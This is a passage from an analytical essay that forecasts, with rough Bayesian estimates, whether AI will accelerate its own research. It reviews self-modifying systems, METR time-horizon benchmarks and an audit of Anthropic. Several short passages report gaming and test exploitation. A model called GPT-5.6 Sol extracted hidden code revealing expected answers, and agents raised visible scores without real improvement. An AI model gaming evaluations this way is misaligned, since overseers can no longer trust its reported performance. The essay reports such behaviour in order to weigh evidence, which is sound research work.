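After the same 18 years, one forecaster's belief has fallen by almost half, while the other's has barely changed. After 20 years the first forecaster's belief would be zero, because they left no room for later dates. A more careful forecaster might put a 70% chance on the next 20 years, 20% on later dates and 10% on never. After 20 years without acceleration, they should still be 67% sure that it is possible, but they would have been badly wrong about when.

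The commenter who expects a missing ability applies similar reasoning to levels of capability. If AI reaches human level at research and no takeoff follows, that shows only that this level was not enough, and the next one might be. Even on this argument, each advance without a takeoff should lower the estimated chance of one a little. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that one of the next ten advances will start a takeoff, with each equally likely to do so. Their estimate should fall to 33% after five advances without a takeoff, and to 9% after nine. The commenter expects the decline to take a while, and by the time it is large, hardware may have grown so much that a takeoff would no longer clearly come from software alone.

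All these calculations assume that we would notice acceleration once it began. Toner and colleagues warn that it could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects at first. The forecaster above gives acceleration a 20% chance by the end of 2046, spread evenly over the two decades. If acceleration would certainly be visible, seeing none by the end of 2036 should lower their estimate to 11%. If there is an even chance that acceleration already under way would still be hidden, the estimate should fall only to 16%.

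## Whether programs that modify themselves are evidence

Researchers publish self-modifying programs in detail, often with the code, whereas acceleration inside a company might stay hidden. These programs also look like small working versions of self-optimising AI. How much one should change an estimate depends on which part of itself it changes, how it decides whether to keep a change, and what stays the same.

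In the table, an agent is a language model together with the code around it, which controls its tools, memory and search.

| Program | What changes | What judges a change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILEPOST GCC (2009), a self-tuning compiler | Optimisation settings for each program it compiles | Speed or size of the compiled program | The list of possible settings |
| Automated design of neural networks | A network's layout, or the rule by which it learns | Accuracy after training | The search program |
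| Gödel machine (a theoretical design) | Any of its own code | A proof that the change is useful | None of its code |
| Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) | A program that asks a language model for better code | Scores on sample problems | The language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | A coding agent's tools and working methods | Coding benchmarks | The language model, and the rules for choosing which agent to modify |
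| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A piece of code that people supply | A scoring program that people supply | AlphaEvolve's own search method |
| AIDE² (2026) | A research agent's search and memory | Private scores on AI research tasks | The language models, and the agent that proposes changes |
| MetaRSI (2026) | Training data, surrounding code, model weights, and the policy for changing them | Coding tests and science questions with known answers | The scoring |

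### From tuned settings to rewritten code

A compiler turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler MILEPOST GCC learned from earlier programs which settings would make a new one run fastest. It could have made itself faster by compiling itself, but a second pass would have improved almost nothing.

Automated network design has more room to improve. A search program proposes networks, trains them, and builds on those that score best. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions two projects, AutoML-Zero and the work behind Lion, that searched over learning algorithms themselves. A better learning algorithm can help train every later model, but the search program stays as its designers wrote it.

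Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that could rewrite all of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. It would make a change only after proving that the change increased its expected success at its goal. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for most changes to an AI system, such a proof is impossible in practice. A new testing tool, for example, might help one language model and confuse another. The design has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because someone could have written it down whether or not acceleration was coming.

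Later systems replaced proof with trial and error. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short "improver" program that prompts a language model for several better versions of some code and returns the one that scores highest. They then ran the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, its average score on a puzzle that involved finding a hidden rule in noisy data rose over the first three rounds. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the results got worse.

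One improver that GPT-4 rewrote also beat the original on five new problems. The average score rose from 21% to 75% on one and from 20.6% to 22.1% on another. The contrast between language models is more informative than these scores, because the same loop lowered performance with a weak model and raised it with a strong one. A loop that fails with today's models may therefore work with next year's. But Zelikman and colleagues say this is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

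### AlphaEvolve and the models that power it

AlphaEvolve improves the language models it runs on, but only slightly. It uses Google's Gemini models to write many variants of a piece of code, scores them, and creates new variants from the best. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for scheduling jobs, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Google has used the rule across its data centres, while *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that similar scheduling projects have reported only simulations or smaller trials.

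This feedback loop is real but very weak. If a 23% speed-up saves only 1% overall, the calculation must have taken about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%. Training computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 10.7-fold a year, so a 1% saving equals about a day and a half of ordinary progress. For the loop to sustain itself, that small advantage would have to help AlphaEvolve more quickly find another saving at least as valuable.

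The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising such code used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. This is good evidence that AI helps researchers, but people who expect steady progress would also have predicted it.

### Four tests of a self-modifying program

AI progress can keep accelerating only if each gain makes later gains come faster. A program's score can rise for several unrelated reasons, and ruling them out requires four tests.

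A program may get better at its tasks without getting better at improving programs. To test whether an improver has itself got better, researchers can give its old and new versions the same starting program and the same budget, then compare the results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this a swap test and shows why watching a single run can't replace it. Suppose an early improver gains 0.1 on program A, and a later one gains 0.8 on program B. The later improver looks eight times better, but B may have been easier to improve, and the early improver might have gained 0.8 on it too.

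The gains may also run out. ECG-RSI, a system that reads heart traces, gained 13 points on outside benchmarks in its first round of self-improvement, 3 in its second and 0.4 in its third. The second test is therefore whether gains persist over many rounds. Self-sustaining acceleration would also require the gains to grow or come faster.

The third test is whether the improvement carries over to new tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent, raised its score from 51% to 93% on the tasks that guided its changes. On two sets of tasks it had not used, it gained only 10 and 13 points. AI research keeps producing unfamiliar problems, so skill at a fixed set of tasks would allow only limited self-improvement.

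The last test is whether the modified program still beats the original when both get equal compute and are scored independently. A program that makes ten attempts at each problem will usually beat one that makes a single attempt, but the original might have done just as well with ten. Scores are also noisy, and Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop that tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that sets a new record will keep about four by luck. Lenient marking can also make a program appear to improve. They describe a system that judged its own answers, and its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%.

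A program that passes only the transfer and fair-scoring tests is a useful tool. The swap and persistence tests are more directly relevant to acceleration, though passing them means little if the scoring was unfair.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from its archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants. That agent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best agent solved 31%, up from 14%.

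The evidence on the swap test is suggestive. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version in which the original agent wrote every change. This version improved but soon levelled off, while the self-modifying version kept improving. Letting the editor change clearly helped, but the two runs were soon editing different agents, so the comparison does not isolate the editor's skill. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent which scores better on coding will be better at modifying itself. This is plausible, since self-modification is a coding task, but an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore selects agents by their descendants' performance.

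The gains continued for much of the roughly two-week run. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced more. They report no sign that improvements came faster as the agents got better, but 80 rounds may have been too few to tell.

The system's best result is that its improvements carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 29% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent that developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original's 20%. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%. The changes therefore helped more than one model, but all of these tasks were in coding.

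The scoring was fairly independent, because running the code shows whether it works. The search still inflated the results somewhat, since the gain was 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search but 16.5 on the full benchmark. A bigger problem is that the headline comparison does not equalise compute. One discovered improvement was to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt, and the comparison does not give the original agent the same extra attempts.

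To estimate a likelihood ratio, I return to the forecaster who gives self-sustaining acceleration a 20% chance by the end of 2046, steady progress 50% and a plateau 30%. A result like this seems about equally likely under acceleration and steady progress, say a probability of 0.8, because it requires only a competent language model and a good search method. Under a plateau, the probability might be 0.6. The weighted average for steady progress and a plateau is about 0.73, so the likelihood ratio is 1.1. The forecaster should move from 20% to 22%, entirely because the result is evidence against a plateau.

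### AIDE²

AIDE², built by Weco AI, is a stronger case because it works on AI research itself. An inner agent with a fixed dollar budget tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model. An outer agent then rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps the rewrite if it raises the inner agent's average score on hidden data. In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a commercial research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

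AIDE² does worst on the swap test. The outer agent in the main run was Weco's own human-built agent, and it never changed. The run therefore shows that one agent can improve another, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Srikanth and colleagues then ran a proper comparison, which they call an ignition test. They took the agent from step 47 and let either that agent or the human-built one improve it further, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The step-47 agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues could not draw a conclusion because the runs varied too much, and they say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

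The evidence for persistent gains is weaker than the seven accepted rewrites suggest. Two more runs accepted only two and four, for an average of 4.3 across the three runs. That is almost exactly the number Chen and colleagues calculate would be accepted if all 99 proposals were useless. A loop making real progress could accept the same number, so the count is almost no help in telling whether the improvements were luck. Five of the seven rewrites also came in the first half of the run. The final agent beat the one from step 47 on two outside benchmarks and lost to it on the other two, so it is hard to say that the second half achieved much.

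AIDE² transfers very well to new tasks. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four outside benchmarks, which had played no part in the selection. One involved speeding up progress on a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem not in the original tasks. The final agent also cheated less on a separate set of programming tasks. The share of cases in which it raised its visible score without a matching real improvement fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this.

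AIDE² also does well on equal compute and independent scoring. Every agent had the same budget for each task, and agents never had access to the hidden scores that decided which of them were kept. Part of the gain came from using the budget better, with prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks. One accepted change fixed a scoring script that failed completely whenever a single test case crashed. That fix may have raised the agent's score during selection without making it better at research, but it would not explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

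The table gives my rough probabilities for these results and for a stronger one that nobody has yet reported. The AIDE² rows are cumulative, while the other two rows each start from 20%.

| Result | Probability if acceleration is coming by 2046 | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 22% |
| AIDE²: gains on new tasks at equal cost | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.3 | 25% |
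| AIDE²: inconclusive swap test | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 23% |
| By 2030, each of five generations beats the last in a swap test, by growing margins | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 | 56% |

I give the first AIDE² result a higher ratio because it concerns research and held up under fair scoring. I lower it only slightly for the inconclusive swap test, because three runs could easily miss a modest improvement. The combined ratio is about 1.2. Someone who has already counted the Darwin Gödel Machine should use a lower figure for AIDE², because both depend on language models having become good at writing code.

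### The evidence across the field

Only a few studies have run better swap tests than AIDE²'s. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as self-improving. Of the 26 that claim to have produced a better improver, only four compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. Only 22% of the 90 repeated the whole process at least twice and scored the results outside that process. The true figure may be lower, because an AI assistant did most of the classification and tended to overcount independent scoring. It found that 60% of the studies used tasks that had played no part in selection, compared with 45% in a sample that people checked.

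MetaRSI, which can change a model's weights as well as the code around it, is the most encouraging of the four. Its developers had the original improver and a revised one each work on a copy of the same system, with equal budgets. The revised improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. This is direct evidence that a system can become better at improving itself. But one comparison cannot show whether the better improver will produce a still better one, or whether the advantage will shrink the next time.

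These loops also work mainly where a computer can easily check the answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. All but two were in fields where success can be checked by running tests, by simulation or by reproducing a known result. The count had more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 new loops was in a field that depends on laboratory work or expert judgement. This supports sceptics who think AI will automate the parts of research that can be clearly scored long before it can choose a research direction. A loop that improved its own choice of research questions and passed an independent check would be much more informative than another loop in coding or mathematics.

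*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones, but "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". That seems right, and it fits the results above.

The survey's finding is only weak evidence against acceleration by 2046. Most of these programs leave the language model untouched, and their budgets are tiny compared with those of the companies that train new models. Company-wide acceleration could easily start without first appearing in any of these small systems. I put the chance of a negative finding in 2026 at 0.95 if acceleration is coming by 2046 and 0.99 if it is not, which lowers a 20% estimate of acceleration to about 19%.

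### Whose self is improving?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only noise. Copies of the same model tend to converge on the same ideas, so the loop needs a source of variety. It also needs a signal that can replace human judgement, and a signal that works for one task may not work for another.

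AlphaEvolve is a good example of how much people still contribute. They write its instructions, its starting code and the program that scores its results, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Alexander Novikov, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told VentureBeat that his team looks for pieces of code where a speed-up will have the most effect. Choosing the goal can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

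Others use the word more loosely. VentureBeat's article describes AlphaEvolve as having improved "the very systems that power itself". *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version in later rounds. A system can meet that definition even if people choose the goals and buy the chips. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a stricter definition to Yudkowsky, under which a system must get better at improving itself, not just at performing tasks. Most of the programs in this section meet the looser definition, but very few have been shown to meet the stricter one.

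For a forecast, what counts as part of the AI itself matters less than whether human work limits how fast it can improve. A person who decides once that training should be cheaper doesn't slow down the thousand improvements that follow. But if someone has to write a new scoring program for every improvement, Amdahl's law limits how much a faster AI can speed up the whole process. People can also keep supplying the chips without limiting the acceleration, as long as it doesn't depend on their supplying them ever faster.

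Researchers could record how much human work each accepted improvement takes. Few do, but Chen and colleagues describe one robotics project that did. Over 123 rounds, people made about two repairs to the surrounding code for every change in skill that the loop accepted, and the robot never succeeded at its target task. If that ratio fell steadily from one generation of systems to the next without the gains shrinking, that would be decent evidence that people were ceasing to be the bottleneck.

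## Whether tests of research skill predict faster research

A self-modifying program depends heavily on the language model inside it, so many researchers test the models' research skill. These tests are easy to repeat, and scores have risen fast. But a high score leads to faster AI progress only if the model is as useful in a company's real work as it is on set tasks, its help lets researchers finish more of what matters, and the extra work improves AI even if the supply of chips stays the same.

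Davidson (2026) describes the later steps in *Updates from METR report*: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. Each step can weaken the effect. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software improves only twice as fast (√4). If software accounts for half of AI progress and hardware continues as before, AI as a whole improves only 1.5 times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the pace of overall progress, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

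### Research tasks with a score

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, contains seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. An agent starts with a working solution and tries to raise its score. When the best agents and human experts each had two hours, the agents scored about four times as high. People gained much more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

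MLE-bench, built by OpenAI, tests AI on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The score is the share of competitions in which the AI would have won a medal. In PaperBench, also from OpenAI, AI has to reproduce 20 recent research papers by writing all the code from scratch. Another AI marks the attempts against thousands of small requirements. CORE-Bench is easier because the AI is given the paper's code and has to get it running. Most of the other scores below come from Clark's *Automating AI Research*.

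| Test | AI scores | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 16.9% (October 2024), 64.4% (February 2026) | Medals depend on past human entries |
| PaperBench | 21% (April 2025) | 41% after 48 hours, on some of the papers |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | 21.5% (September 2024), 95.5% (December 2025) | None given |
| PostTrainBench: fine-tune a small model | 25% to 28% (April 2026) | 51% for the versions companies released |
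| Anthropic's test: speed up code that trains a small model | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025), 52 times (April 2026) | 4 times, after four to eight hours |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the result in the last row depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real training speed-up. The result resembles self-optimising AI because faster training code helps to build the next model, but experts have already worked hard on the code that trains the largest models. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini's training code cut training time by 1%.

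### METR's time horizon

In RE-Bench, whether people or AI did better depended on how long they had. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a skilled person needs for a task as a measure of its difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time for tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

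METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which amounts to

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on a three-hour task and 1 to 4, or 20%, on a 48-hour task.

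The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people timed on them were new to each project. An experienced employee would often need less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do that employee's day of work.

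Horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Recently they have doubled about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

That change could be an early sign of acceleration, but it has other possible explanations. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes it to companies rapidly increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

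A tenfold increase in time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best horizon rose from 4 minutes in 2023 to 40 minutes in 2024, almost exactly across this easier range, so progress in that period was probably less impressive than it looked. This can't explain the fast growth since then, which has all been on longer tasks.

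The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR's more skilled professionals attempted the harder tasks, but this hasn't been tested.

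### When the scale runs out

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and called this "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom. That is 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress at the recent rate, so the test could hardly distinguish a model that was on trend from one that was most of a year ahead.

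The trouble was a shortage of hard tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31. If a suite has ten 16-hour tasks and b is 1, a model with a 32-hour horizon will solve 6.7 of them on average, and a model with a 128-hour horizon will solve 8.9. A fourfold difference in horizon therefore changes the score by only about two tasks, which luck or a couple of faulty tasks could easily hide.

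Cheating could also hide whether test scores predict faster research. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same tools. On one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

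Once an indicator has reached the top of its scale, it barely helps us distinguish steady progress from acceleration. We would expect a result of "at least 16 hours" under either, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

METR replaced the suite in November 2026 with one that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months.

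AI did much worse on the new tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, finding none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scores on these tests can still rise a lot, and the tests cover a skill that sceptics expect AI to lack for longest.

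Longer tasks won't solve the problem for good, because someone has to spend weeks or months on each one to establish how long it takes a human. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, AI has to recreate a complex program without its source code, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents already complete versions that would take people weeks. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one participant thinks METR may soon be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

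### Set tasks and real work

AI companies have begun to measure horizons on their own employees' tasks, and these are far shorter than the horizons inferred from general benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% reliability, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would trail the tests by about a year and a half, which matters a lot for a forecast about 2028 but hardly at all for one about 2046. Naam says the gap is widening. OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. A widening gap would be a serious problem for anyone extrapolating from tests, but four months is a short period, and the size of the gap depends on how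 Naam inferred the benchmark horizons.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of employees' most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, and employees may have changed which tasks they gave Claude over that period.

### What developers believe and what they finish

In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's summary on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

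The slowdown was measured with early-2025 models and people who knew their code extremely well, so it is poor evidence about current AI. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more worrying, because most claims of large productivity gains come from people judging their own work.

METR tried to repeat the experiment, but by early 2026 many developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks they least wanted to do unaided. Developers from the original trial now seemed to need about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no change. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where AI helped most.

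METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This pilot is a small version of a trial that Cunningham and colleagues wanted. Their threshold for self-sustaining progress was about 15% more research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1.8-fold gain would meet that threshold only if the two models were less than about four points apart. But the pilot used a single task with a clear score, and AI helps most with that kind of work, so the gain across a whole research job is probably smaller.

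Anthropic's best-known productivity figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code by May. Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code. It also says that human code review has become a bottleneck, as we would expect from Amdahl's law.

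Some of the extra work would not have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were presumably useful, but Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of anyone's time, so counting them as four years of research labour would overstate how much they speed up AI progress.

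Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent said AI let them produce four times as much on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In the 2025 trial, developers believed they were 25% faster but were actually 16% slower, so they overestimated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the fourfold estimate to about 2.7. Cotra reports that staff informally put the figure at about 12 by November, which the same correction would reduce to eight. Nobody knows whether people make the same error with much better tools, but only an enormous error could produce an estimate of 12 if AI gave no speedup at all.

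### Clark's case and training towards the tests

Clark argued in May 2026 that the benchmarks, though each has flaws, all show the same trend. AI has gone from about 2% to 93.9% on SWE-bench, it can reproduce papers, and it manages other AI agents. He concludes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but he is less sure about research.

Clark doubts that this uncertainty matters much. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something bigger, find out what breaks and fix it. AI that was good at this routine work could keep improving AI without brilliant ideas, though more slowly than with them. Clark also notes, as evidence against his view, that he has seen no comparably impressive machine insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's move 37 surprised expert players.

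Most of Clark's tests share the flaw that a computer can check the answer. Companies train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, so scores on ten of these benchmarks can all rise without AI getting any better at choosing a research direction. Adding up benchmarks would work well if their flaws were unrelated, because the errors would tend to cancel.

Training towards the tests can make scores misleading in two ways. First, a model may learn a benchmark's quirks, which raises its score but not its ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a few successes on the longest tasks, through luck or overfitting, can noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Private tasks help to prevent overfitting, and the trend held up when METR introduced new ones, so overfitting is unlikely to explain most of the progress. Second, the ability may be real but narrow, and new tests of the same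 kind won't reveal the narrowness. The useless evaluations that AI designed for METR and the short horizons in real work suggest this is happening.

Anthropic has tried to test research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude was about to pursue a wrong approach, and asked older and newer Claude models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, its best of April 2026, 64% of the time. But for 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI was therefore becoming useful for catching mistakes, but was still much worse than a researcher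 who was already making good choices.

Anthropic argues, as Clark does, that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people could spend all their time choosing directions, which is a small part of the work. This shows that a large speed-up is possible, but not that it would keep growing. If choosing directions takes 5% of the work and only people can do it, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to 20-fold. The speed-up can keep growing past that only if the human share keeps shrinking, so AI's judgement matters a great deal.

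### Which measures separate the rival views

The table ranks possible findings by how much they should change an estimate of self-sustaining acceleration by the end of 2046. Each row starts from 20%, and the probabilities are rough guesses.

| Finding by the end of 2028 | Probability if acceleration is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In randomised trials on messy research, each new generation of models adds a larger speed-up than the last | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 47% |
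| In blind comparisons, experts prefer AI's research directions to those of good researchers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Horizons in companies' real work grow as fast as those on tests | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 29% |
| Staff at a leading company report a 20-fold uplift | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 26% |
| Merged code per engineer doubles again | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 22% |
| The time horizon passes one working month | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 22% |
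| AI gets nearly full marks on MLE-bench and PaperBench | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 21% |

The time horizon ranks low because its threshold is too easy to reach. Starting from about 40 hours in November 2026, the time horizon would reach around 480 hours by the end of 2028 at the old seven-month doubling time, nearly three times a working month. At the recent doubling time, it would reach about 4,900 hours. Only a threshold above 4,900 hours would distinguish acceleration from the current trend, and no existing test suite could measure a time horizon that long.

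A well-chosen threshold can still make the horizon useful. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. The test worked because the two possibilities implied clearly different horizons, both of which METR could measure at the time.

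Randomised trials come first because the views' predictions differ most there. If the sceptics are right that AI lacks judgement, the gain from each new model should shrink as the checkable work runs out, whereas it should stay the same or grow if AI is learning to do the rest as well. The likelihood ratio of 3.5 is moderate because the trials measure only labour uplift, and a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow AI progress.

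## Whether AI has already sped up progress inside AI companies

Forecasters would rely less on tests and trials if they could see how fast a company's best models were improving. Public releases show this only partly, because staff often use a model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as in an earlier reference period. METR guessed that AI was the main cause. This is the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI progress, but it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

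### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

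The team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the team did learn when each model became available to most employees. Those dates put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

### How the capability index works

The public part of METR's case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models built two years apart rarely take the same tests, since old tests become too easy and new ones would have been hopeless for the older models. An index can still compare them through models that took both. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit this formula:

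expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that Epoch built on a similar scale. In the formula, *a* measures how sharply scores rise with ability. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Models 10, 20 and 30 points above that level should score 73%, 88% and 95%, respectively.

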